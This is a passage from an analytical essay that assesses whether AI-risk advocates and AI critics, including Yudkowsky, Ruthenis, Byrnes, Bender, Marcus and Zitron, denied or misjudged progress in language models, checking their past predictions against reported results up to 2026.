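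Deep learning's rise began around 2012, and Yudkowsky still doubted how far it would go long after its first big successes. But nobody could have known in 2012, or even in 2020, whether it would lead to general intelligence. He revised his view slowly as the models improved, rather than refusing the evidence. He has been less open about when and why he changed his mind about neural networks in general, and critics who have searched for an explanation say they can't find one.

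Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think his mistake about neural networks is unimportant. Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, credited him with admitting the mistake but complained that his conclusions had stayed the same though the technology had completely changed. A reader quoted the review in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a MIRI employee replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". In the employee's account, Yudkowsky had hunches about which method would work, and some were wrong, but his main claim was that any sufficiently powerful system would be extremely hard to make safe. The employee compared this to playing a top chess program, which you can predict will win even though you can't predict its moves.

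That defends the argument about risk, but the guess was still wrong, even if nothing depended on it. The employee also said Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about methods for as long as they had known him. That description doesn't fit 2000, when the institute had a particular design in mind and based both its dates and its promise of safety on it.

MIRI's later research was arguably less tied to any one method. Critics see its reliance on logicians and mathematicians in the 2010s as a bet against neural networks. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had never assumed that AI would run on logic. He wrote that when a problem contains several confusing obstacles, it helps to assume away all but one and study that one.

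His example was the "tiling agents" problem. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good, and the successor will act on its own proofs in the same logical system. The first AI must then prove that everything provable in that system is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of the usual strength cannot prove this about itself. The AI can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system than its own, so the system must get weaker with each generation.

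The difficulty is stated in logic, but a neural network that redesigned itself would also need some reason to trust the new version. So the use of logic doesn't show that MIRI expected logical AI. How MIRI spent its time is slightly better evidence of what it expected. An institute that expected neural networks to become extremely powerful by the 2020s would have had good reason to study them closely, and for years MIRI put most of its effort elsewhere.

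Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime member of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, gave a different defence in 2023. He wrote that he, Yudkowsky and nearly every other LessWrong reader who had looked at neural networks had misjudged the timing. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and his main objection was that nobody could see inside them well enough to make them safe. Gwern also recalled that neural networks looked feeble in 2008, when even one of their most enthusiastic promoters could claim little more than winning a contest on handwritten digits.

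This is too generous about the posts. In them, Yudkowsky questioned whether neural networks would produce intelligence at all, as well as whether they would be safe. There were also more signs of promise than Gwern allows. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton presented a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. He trained it to reproduce pictures of handwritten characters, which forced it to compress each picture into a short description. A second, small network then learned to name the characters from those descriptions. Only the second step needed labelled examples, so the first could learn from far more data. But the network handled only handwriting, and seeing a general method for AI in it would have taken unusual foresight.

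### A memory that did not hold up

The most damaging version of the story is that Yudkowsky still believed in symbolic AI well into the deep learning era. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the reader who had quoted Collier wrote that "as of around 2015 or 2016" Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. In the quoted passage, Collier said only that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years. The commenter added the dates and the preference for symbolic AI.

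Another user said the claim appeared to be made up, and quoted the line about a computer the size of the moon. The first commenter insisted that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after 2008 or meant something else by symbolic AI. A third user asked for the original post, and said that if it existed it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

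On 18 January 2026 the commenter added a correction after finding the old Facebook comments, admitting to having "misremembered some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI. The commenter dated these exchanges to around 2016 to 2018 and told readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable memory. The commenter had also told the story in several other discussions, and added much the same notice to at least five comments within half an hour.

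Those commenters dated the exchange differently, one to 2015 or 2016 and another to around 2017, and one claimed to remember it vividly. A writer on LessWrong gave a more careful version, describing a discussion they had read rather than taken part in. In that version, Yudkowsky accepted that the deep learning revolution was evidence for neural networks but still doubted that they were the best route. The writer was unsure about the part concerning symbolic AI.

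The correction withdraws the commenter's testimony without listing which details were wrong. This removes the evidence that Yudkowsky preferred symbolic AI, but it doesn't show that he believed in deep learning in 2016, and his remarks to Fridman make it likely that he had doubts around then. He wrote in his 2008 post that symbolic AI would fail on any computer, so anyone who wants to revive the claim that he preferred it needs a later statement in his own words.

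Someone can doubt deep learning without preferring symbolic rules, though the two positions are easy to confuse. The alternatives to deep learning cover a wide range of methods, including simulated evolution, programs that reason with probabilities, and programs that write other programs.

### Confidence and company

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts give no probability that neural networks would succeed, so they can't be scored as forecasts. Their scorn is a poor guide to how sure he was, since a person who gives an idea a 30% chance of working can mock it as harshly as a person who gives it 1%. The institute was clearer about its confidence in its 2000 statement, which gave a range of years and called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. That makes the forecast less arrogant than its most quoted dates suggest, though the earliest year in the range was just five years away.

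The posts also don't show what other people who feared AI believed. Yudkowsky influenced many of them, and Gwern's account suggests that Yudkowsky's misjudgement was common on LessWrong. But Gwern names an exception, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and expected neural networks to reach human level in the mid-2020s. Legg was partly right for the wrong reasons, because he relied not only on growing computing power but also on discoveries in neuroscience that current systems barely use. He was also worried about AI, and in 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century.

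Hinton and Bengio, who had long defended neural networks, began warning about extinction only later. A commenter on *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recalls asking Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, about "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's old term for safe AI, at a conference in 2014. Bengio jokingly asked whether the questioner was a journalist, then said that such worries were a very long way off. This is one person's memory from more than a decade ago, so it deserves the same caution as the Facebook story.

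## Safety researchers who doubt language models

Yudkowsky doubted neural networks long before ChatGPT. A smaller group of extinction-risk advocates has continued to doubt language models as they improved. These researchers expect AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone, but think some method other than language models will produce it. Their technical objections resemble those of hype critics such as Marcus, so the charge of denial fits them more literally than it fits anyone else who fears extinction.

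Nobody has counted the safety researchers who doubt language models. Steven Byrnes, one of the best known, guessed in 2025 that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That figure is probably too high, since several of the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewees expected something quite different from language models.

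### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed minds reason. In *A Bear Case*, a long list of predictions published on LessWrong on 5 March 2025, he argued that a language model learns a huge stock of templates from its training data and does well on problems close to one of them. Bigger models have more templates, so they stay coherent for longer, but he thought a long project would eventually move beyond all of them because the work keeps producing new things to keep track of. He expected reinforcement learning to help mainly where a computer can check the answer. He also thought people flattered the models by picking the sensible reading of a vague answer and crediting the model with it.

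Ruthenis gave the bear case an 80% chance of being right. When asked what AI would still be unable to do at the end of 2025, he named three things and put the probability at 76% for each. He was 95% sure of each prediction if the bear case was right, and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. That is a minimum, because the predictions could also come true if the bear case was wrong.

| Prediction in *A Bear Case* or its comments | What has happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
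|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the hardest tier, and near-perfect scores came in September 2026 | Failed: he expected it too soon |
| AI will still fall for simple trick questions at the end of 2025 | Even in November 2026 the best models were inconsistent on *Humanity's First Exam* | Met |
| No model will play unfamiliar games well by the end of 2025 purely through skills learned elsewhere | Outsiders can't tell which games a company used in training | Open |
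| AI is unlikely to solve problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | Failed |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week | Failed for the products with those names |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Some did, but AI has also solved open problems almost unaided | Failed as a general rule |
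| Reinforcement learning will not carry over meaningfully to work that is hard to check | Models still design poor AI evaluations, but do far better on freelance projects | Open |
| Language models will still be tools in the 2030s, and present methods will not produce general intelligence | The date has not arrived | Open |

The third prediction to which he assigned 76% probability was that AI would not consistently suggest useful research directions for his own work, and only he can judge whether that prediction was right.

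Ruthenis's claim about sheer size is untested, because the GPT-6 that OpenAI released in 2026 is almost certainly not the model he meant. He was thinking of models trained with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. A commenter on *A Bear Case* calculated that such a model would need a training system costing about $300 billion and was more likely to arrive in 2030 than in 2029. Still, a reader who relied on his forecast for the next few years of products would have been badly misled.

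His doubts about autonomous innovation had some early support. The makers of an AI system announced that it had solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but readers then found essentially the same solution in the literature. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved another Erdős problem more or less on its own, and that nobody had found that result in earlier work.

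Mathematics weakened Ruthenis's case the most. In the comments, he distinguished between proving a precisely stated conjecture, which a computer can check, and deciding which conjectures are worth proving, which it can't. He expected reinforcement learning to improve only the first skill, and doubted it would improve enough to solve the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions such as the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a model trained to prove extremely hard theorems would have to learn which intermediate results are useful, since it could not finish the proofs otherwise.

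Ruthenis objected that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and that a model with no sense of direction might make a million long attempts before it succeeded once. The suggested remedy was to start with short problems and keep doubling their length. He predicted that "this will somehow not work" because models would hit a limit on how far they could follow a chain of new ideas.

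He gave no length for that limit, so it could still appear, but METR's time horizons have since grown from about an hour to about a working week. The Riemann proof also supports Kokotajlo's view. People already knew the hypothesis was worth proving, but a proof that long depends on many intermediate results, which a person or an AI had to choose. It is still arguable how many of them Alpöge chose.

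### What would change his mind

Ruthenis had allowed for this kind of surprise, writing in his essay that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. When a commenter asked what would change his mind, he listed several things, including a good score on the Millennium Prize problems, agents that could build a huge codebase for a novel problem without help, and all competent programmers switching to "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software and AI writes it. Another commenter objected that he was promising to change his mind once AGI had already arrived. He conceded the point and said that in practice some subtle observation he couldn't yet name would probably persuade him.

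Ruthenis's coding conditions are now partly satisfied. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer of almost four decades reports writing their last line of code by hand in late 2025 and shipping plenty of AI-written code since. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author raised their probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But the tasks it describes are easy to verify and, according to the author, need little original thinking, whereas Ruthenis had asked for a novel problem.

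Programmers' reports differed widely. Around the start of 2026, two LessWrong users compared their experiences with Claude Opus 4.5. One had tried to build a note-taking app, first from a detailed plan and then from a loose one, and said the model couldn't "code its way out of a wet paper bag". The other worked in a codebase of a million lines and used AI agents for 80% to 90% of changes, but still designed the system personally. The first user wondered whether lack of skill was the problem and planned to keep trying. Someone who keeps testing a tool after reporting that it fails is not in denial, even if the report is unrepresentative.

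80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean tasks and messy ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it include a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Ruthenis came closest to denial in a comment on *A Bear Case* that called all improvement since GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, "window dressing". He accepted that newer models solved harder puzzles in mathematics and coding, but denied that this brought them nearer to general intelligence, so he was disputing what the gains meant. That judgement has aged badly, because it is hard to argue that GPT-3.5 was already fundamentally capable of the Riemann proof.

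Ruthenis had also considered the charge of denial, and argued that believers in language models were the ones ignoring evidence. He thought safety researchers fell for the hype because they dreaded it being true, and were so anxious to avoid wishful thinking that they accepted bad news too easily. In a footnote, he admitted to a nagging worry that he might be the one retreating from the evidence.

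A few months later, another researcher told Ruthenis that Claude 4 had helped turn a rough idea into a proof, a task for which earlier models had been useless. Ruthenis replied that he would have expected this kind of improvement, but admitted he hadn't said so in advance. He said he would start to worry if models rapidly got better at producing new ideas on their own. He added that his account might be wrong, and that models could be on course to generate ideas better than any human by 2030. He was still weighing the evidence, and his failed predictions were forecasting errors. To show that he was in denial, a critic would need a statement in which he rejected the proof after learning of it.

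### Byrnes and learning on the job

Byrnes studies the safety of a kind of AI that does not exist yet, one that would learn the way the brain does. He objects that developers freeze a language model's numbers after training, whereas a person's brain keeps changing as they work. Anything the model later picks up about a particular job has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

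In a comment on *A Bear Case*, Byrnes explained why this matters more for some jobs than others. Someone who builds a company or an unusual piece of software learns many connected facts about who does what, which parts depend on which, and what the team has already tried. None of this is on the internet, so a model can't have learned it in training. Byrnes thought language models absorb such material better than people do over seconds or minutes. But people keep improving over weeks and months, and he expected models to struggle with that "now and forever".

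Byrnes offered a way to tell the two kinds of job apart. Suppose Alice is halfway through a long task and her employer replaces her with Bob, a clever generalist. If Bob can carry on after a short talk with her and a look at her notes, the task needs little accumulated understanding, and Byrnes expected future models to be able to do it, however long it was. If Bob would need months to catch up, Byrnes expected the models to fail.

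Gwern Branwen noticed something similar in METR's data on human experts. People who fail at a task in four hours often succeed if they have 48. They may get a step wrong repeatedly, but once they learn it, they get it right almost every time. An AI with a fixed error rate at each step becomes less likely to finish as the number of steps grows.

METR's week-long tasks don't refute Byrnes, because they are mostly self-contained, so Bob could take them over. This is a fair defence, since Byrnes made the exception in 2025, before the results came in.

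In April 2023 he wrote that he expected language models to "plateau". In June 2026 he added a note to that post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word, which he blamed on sloppy thinking. He compared language models to the chess engine Stockfish. Its 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but none of them is going to take over the world. Language models, he wrote, may similarly keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter a great deal.

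The Stockfish analogy makes Byrnes's position clear but gives little reason to believe it. Each new Stockfish plays better chess and does nothing else, whereas language models have moved from writing paragraphs to building software, proving theorems and hacking into companies. The list of things they do badly has kept getting shorter. Byrnes needs to explain why they will stop gaining abilities before they acquire the important ones, and his explanation is the argument about learning on the job.

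The note also makes his view harder to test. Many readers would take "plateau" to mean that progress would level off, and on that reading his claim was wrong. The revised view is compatible with any score on any existing benchmark. To his credit, when another user asked whether he meant only the original text-predicting models, Byrnes said that his doubts also cover language models with far more reinforcement learning, data and computing power, so he can't later exempt those models. He also said that he has never published a full case for his view and doesn't plan to.

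Byrnes does not name a result that would change his mind, but two of his claims each imply one. He claims that language models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, and he expects them to help with it only as much as good software tools do. A language model that invented a new kind of AI with little human direction would refute that. A company could test his other claim, about Alice and Bob, by giving an engineer and a model the same large, private and unusual codebase, letting both work on it for six months, and then setting them problems that depend on what they should have learned. If the model did as well as the engineer, Byrnes would be wrong about the main thing he says these systems lack.

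A dispute is likely if a company modifies a language model so that its weights keep changing as it works. Byrnes could call the result a new method, while his opponents could call it an upgrade. He would need to say which it is before anyone builds it.

Byrnes accepts the systems' current abilities and predicts limits they will never pass, so none of this is capability denial. He corrected his wording publicly on the original post. But his forecast has no date and no agreed test, so people could go on believing it indefinitely even if it is wrong.

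### How much a new method would delay things

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In its usual form, something that has lasted *t* years has a *t* / (*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more, so it has a 25% chance of ending within the next *t*/3 years.

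The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives the same chance of an advance as important as deep learning within a little over five years. Alexander points out that many people who expect language models to reach AGI on their own give similar dates. He also expects a new method to spread quickly, because AI companies already have the computing power and would only have to redirect it.

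The answer depends heavily on how big a change AGI requires, which is the point in dispute. If AGI needed an advance as basic as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, the same rule would give about 25 years. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need such an advance because the brain is a neural network. The calculation also estimates only when the next big advance will come, and that advance may not be the right one or may not be enough. Alexander accepts in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI could get stuck on continuous learning and memory in a way that makeshift notes can't fix, which is close to Byrnes's argument.

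Alexander is criticizing people who use the need for a new method as a reason to stop worrying, which neither Ruthenis nor Byrnes does. Ruthenis guessed in 2025 that the missing ideas would take five to 15 years. Byrnes says they will probably take five to 25 years, but could take less or more. Both ranges overlap with Alexander's, so the three disagree less about timing than one would expect from their arguments.

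A reply to *A Bear Case* accepted nearly all of Ruthenis's criticisms but still expected human-level AI soon. Its author compared a language model to a genius with severe amnesia who can't stay on task. Such a person would be almost useless at work, but would need only a memory and some self-discipline to become useful, and developers were already building rough versions of both. A sceptical reader answered that each missing part might take two years or two decades, and that the lack of a working version so far was some evidence that it was hard to build. Since then, the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete has supported the author's optimism about agents, but not yet about the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.

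### Why they are still worried

Ruthenis expected someone to find the new approach, probably in the 2030s, perhaps at a major company or a start-up. He wrote that, by default, everyone would die less than a year later. Several commenters who shared his doubts about language models thought this was far too confident.

A METR researcher who did not share those doubts argued that AI usually advances through many small improvements. Programmers competing to train a small language model quickly had cut the time 15-fold by combining 21 innovations. The researcher estimated that even the transformer had less than doubled the rate of progress. A takeover within a year of the discovery would need a jump of about eightfold. Ruthenis answered that big advances tend to come from neglected lines of work, just as cars did not come from breeding better horses. His answer addressed where a new design comes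 from, but he declined to argue about how abruptly its abilities would grow, which left the one-year claim without much support.

Byrnes also takes seriously the possibility of a sudden leap, in which a small group finds the right method and its AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, with little warning from earlier systems. He wrote in 2025 that most of his colleagues now found this idea laughable, but that he still believed it. One researcher replied that an extreme version, in which a team with no more computing power than 32 high-end chips makes that jump in under two weeks, had a 3% chance of happening. The same researcher thought the enormous investment in AI was only weak evidence against sudden leaps, since it was about twice as likely if progress is gradual.

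Neither man takes much comfort from how current chatbots behave. In December 2023 Ruthenis argued in a post that current AIs provide nearly no data relevant to aligning AGI. He reasoned that a general intelligence may work very differently inside, so a language model's good behaviour is little evidence of how a general intelligence would behave. One critic asked him to imagine that hostile aliens were on their way, and scientists had captured an animal from their planet and taught it to summarise novels and follow instructions. The critic argued that this wouldn't prove the aliens safe, but would surely be some evidence. The critic is right that "nearly no data" is too strong, but Ruthenis's reasoning explains how someone can think that language models will fall short of general intelligence and still expect AI to kill everyone.

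## Critics of hype and of present harms

Ruthenis and Byrnes are skeptical of language models but still expect AI to kill people. Most of the well-known skeptics do not expect that. Some of them study language, some study how institutions adopt new technology, and one writes a newsletter about tech companies' finances. Their defenders say they differ too much to be accused of denial as a group. They do differ, but they could still all have made the same mistake, so a fair assessment has to examine each record separately.

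### Two camps or nine

The best-known attempt to judge these critics together is Newton's division between "real and dangerous" and "fake and it sucks", from the December 2024 essay "The phony comforts of AI skepticism". Newton said the second camp was so fixated on AI's current limits that it missed the advances. Stiefel's *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* lists several replies from the following days.

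One reply came from Marcus, the essay's main target. Newton had emailed him one afternoon, received a set of notes, and published two hours later. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus allowed that some of the essay was "dead-on" but ranked it among the most poorly considered things Newton had written. Another reply, *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, came from Karpf, who calls himself an AI sceptic. He gave the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who says the company will within a few years build a digital god that will "solve all of physics". A person can disbelieve that, as Karpf does, and still use ChatGPT every day.

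Riley gave the fullest reply, sorting the sceptics into groups by what they believe. Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, counted at least nine. They include cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers, the scholars around Gebru and Bender, and the "Princeton school" of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Marcus has a group to himself because he fits several of the others. Riley put Willison, a programmer, among the people who enjoy finding out how the models work and where they break, and Willison thought the description sounded right.

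Riley asked of each group whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. The answer was no for every group except the "neo-Luddite wing", where it was "kind of". That wing contains the newsletter writer Ed Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. When Riley pressed Newton on Bluesky to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only those names.

So Newton had described one part of a movement as if it were the whole. But Riley's question is easy to pass, because hardly any serious person thinks AI is fake, and the charge of denial is about narrower claims. Riley says the cognitive scientists think language models match patterns well but are relatively limited at reasoning, forming abstractions and solving novel problems. That is a claim about capability, and the Riemann hypothesis was a novel problem. By contrast, teachers who worry that students will let a chatbot do their thinking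 assume that it does so well enough for the students to get away with it. Riley's groups mostly reflect what people care about, and two people in different groups may have made the same prediction about what the models would never do.

### Bender, Mitchell and the parrot

Emily Bender's best-known early argument about language models is a story about an octopus. She and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, published it in 2020, and Weil presents it in a magazine profile of Bender.

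Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages along an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

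In an appendix, they tried a simpler test, giving GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the words "Three plus five equals" and letting it continue. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 and argued that it would be beyond any model trained only on text. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had already described GPT-3, which was trained only on text. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorization can't explain much of the result.

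This prediction about future ability was proved wrong very quickly. The error also exposes a problem in the larger argument, which is that the octopus fails when something new comes up because it lacks meaning. If that reasoning is sound, a model's success at new things is evidence that it has learned some meaning. A critic can drop the link between meaning and performance and maintain that the model lacks meaning however well it performs. No test result can refute that claim, but the claim also doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

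The paper that made "stochastic parrot" famous came out the following year. Bender and Gebru wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru. The paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a joke that *In defense of stochastic parrots* mentions. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months after it dismissed Gebru.

Most of the paper concerns the problems with making models ever larger, such as their energy use and training data too vast for anyone to check for bias. The paper is less dismissive of the models' performance than its authors' reputation suggests. It accepts that large models were beating tests of language understanding, but questions whether those tests measured understanding. Its concern about harm depends on the models being good at producing text, because people mistake a machine's output for somebody's considered opinion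 only if it reads like one.

The dispute is over the passage on meaning. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a model's text is not grounded in "communicative intent", in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic sympathetic to the paper, went through the passage sentence by sentence and is most comfortable defending the first of these claims. Salvaggio compares the model to a dog that can go to church without being Catholic. Much of the training text consists of people telling each other things, but the model learns the form of that text without intending to communicate anything.

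The other two are harder to defend. Salvaggio finds the one about the reader hardest to accept, since companies train models on people's ratings of their answers and so tune the text to an imagined reader. On the one about the world, he argues that a model which looks up a timetable to check whether a train has left is more useful but is still only handling text. This argument doesn't address what researchers have found inside such networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but the network had built a model of the game from sequences of symbols.

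"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also says that a language model stitches its sequences together "haphazardly". That is the only word in the paper's definition that describes performance, and it has held up worst. Haphazard stitching would not produce 17 million lines of Lean that pass several proof checkers.

Bender and Mitchell published separate updates in 2026, so a judgment about Bender's current view doesn't necessarily apply to Mitchell's. Salvaggio often cites Mitchell's update and advises people to read it first. Salvaggio's own view has also shifted, at least for AI agents. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for them after seeing an Anthropic vice-president's diagram of how agents work together in the company's coding tool, and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead.

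Bender has kept her view of meaning and added a claim that is easier to check. In a January 2026 article, she lists things people call AI, including programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and generate text. She argues that calling them all one thing creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly, when they are separate systems and all "purpose-built". She is right about the protein and chess programs. But a single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems, and its developers did not build a separate system for each task. Read literally, her claim denies an ability that current models have, as anyone with a chatbot can quickly confirm. Her article is about how loosely people use the term, though, so this may be a careless sentence more than a considered denial.

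### "It only predicts the next word"

Few people who repeat the parrot line have read the paper. They mostly know a shorter version, that a chatbot just guesses the next word. The journalist Kelsey Piper attacked that version in April 2026 in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She was criticizing Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in *The Atlantic* that language models produce writing by making statistical guesses about which word is likely to follow another.

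Piper installed the original GPT-2, which has had no training beyond text prediction, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with a president who resigned "under fire" and was then elected to Congress. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of the story and went on to the letters of a Mrs Taylor. Developers train models such as Claude and ChatGPT further, first to follow instructions and then to prefer answers that people rate as accurate or helpful. Piper argues that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from this further training. She also points out that a modern model will write improbable text on request, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely word.

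A reader replied in the comments that every language model is a next-word predictor at every stage. In the reader's view, later training shifts the probabilities, and nearly all the information was already in the model.

The reader is right about the mechanism. ChatGPT still works out a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and picks one, so Piper goes too far when she calls Harper's sentence false. Her experiment is also weaker than it looks because, as she admits, GPT-2 is weak even for a pure text predictor. GPT-3 could do sums at the same stage of training, so size accounts for part of the gap between GPT-2 and Claude. But she is right that the phrase misleads people about ability, since picking the right next word in a proof may take a lot of mathematics.

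The same reader had tried a Claude model on a large addition to a software project and thought that, at best, it saved no time. If AI is so good at programming, the reader asked, where is the flood of software? That is a reasonable question about economics, and a critic who asked only that would have a much stronger case, because it doesn't depend on whether language models are parrots.

### Marcus and the wall

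Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He argued that making networks bigger might already be producing diminishing returns, and that the measures that improved with size did not capture real comprehension. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

The title of Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong. GPT-4 arrived a year later and did far better than its predecessors on almost every test, and the gains have continued for more than four years. Marcus's defenders reply that he meant reliability, which has lagged behind, and the inconsistent answers on *Humanity's First Exam* give that some support. They also argue that companies got past the wall by doing what he had recommended. Their best example is the Riemann proof, which paired Claude with a symbolic proof checker.

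That second reply shows that some of Marcus's advice was right, but it doesn't support his title's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Claude is a product of deep learning, and so is the reinforcement learning that improved it. His defenders would have a much stronger case today if he had written that *text prediction alone* was hitting a wall.

Marcus has since made his doubts easier to test. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, about which of ten tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and Brundage wins if AI manages at least eight. Someone in denial would have little reason to agree in advance on what would prove him wrong. But the bar is high enough that Marcus could win even if AI does several things that would have astonished his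 readers in 2022.

Marcus was more accurate about what people would do with AI systems than about how far the systems would improve. In *A brief update* (2025), he listed two predictions from December 2022 among his successes: that AI would mass-produce misinformation and that chatbots would cause deaths. He said both had happened. He also noted that Disney had drawn extensively on his work with the artist Reid Southen in a lawsuit over images that copy film characters. He called the prediction about deaths "confirmed", which is a little strong, because a chatbot's contribution to any one death is hard to establish. Still, both warnings were early and specific, and the one about misinformation assumed that models would write fluently and cheaply.

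### Zitron's predictions

Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter that had close to 115,000 subscribers by August 2026. News programmes often book him to argue that AI is a bubble. From the beginning, he has combined claims about the AI business with claims about what AI can do. *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, published in March 2024, opens with OpenAI's chief technology officer failing to say what data had trained the company's video generator. Later that year, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, he quoted a question he had asked that March: "What if artificial intelligence isn't actually capable of doing much more" than it was doing then?

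By the summer he was stating this as a claim, no longer as a question. Piper's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, in The Argument, quotes him as writing that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". She thinks his argument about the business of AI was sensible in 2024, when companies were telling investors that AI had not affected their revenues and the whole industry was betting on models that did not yet exist. Then the models improved, and the price of using one as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level.

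Luu published the most careful check of Zitron's record in September 2026, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. He had seen a post on a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts that mocked Zitron's failed predictions, and couldn't tell whether its author had picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favor either right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He excluded predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that were unfalsifiable, or that were almost certain to come true.

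Luu excluded at least one prediction that would have counted in Zitron's favour. The Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Luu found that the original said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction came true. Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

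Luu writes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything" in the remaining claims. ChatGPT chose the candidate claims, and Luu warns that his own post almost certainly contains mistakes, so this isn't an error rate for all of Zitron's writing. But the individual failures are easy to verify, and many are about business.

| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion |
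| Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million by the end of that year |
| The coding company Cursor would go for a fire-sale price, and $10 billion was not plausible | It sold in 2026 for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026" | The quarter ended without a crash |

The last two entries come from the selection in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Luu was struck by how certain Zitron sounded. A forecaster who says someone should be fired for naming a number should almost never be wrong about that number. The analysis behind the predictions doesn't inspire confidence either. The journalist Timothy B. Lee looked at the spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue and found that it counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months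 as one.

None of this shows capability denial, because someone can be bad at predicting share prices and still be well informed about software. The evidence for denial is in what Zitron said about progress that had already happened. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI's products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He also answered "Have they?" when an interview host said that people who use the models for work find them much improved.

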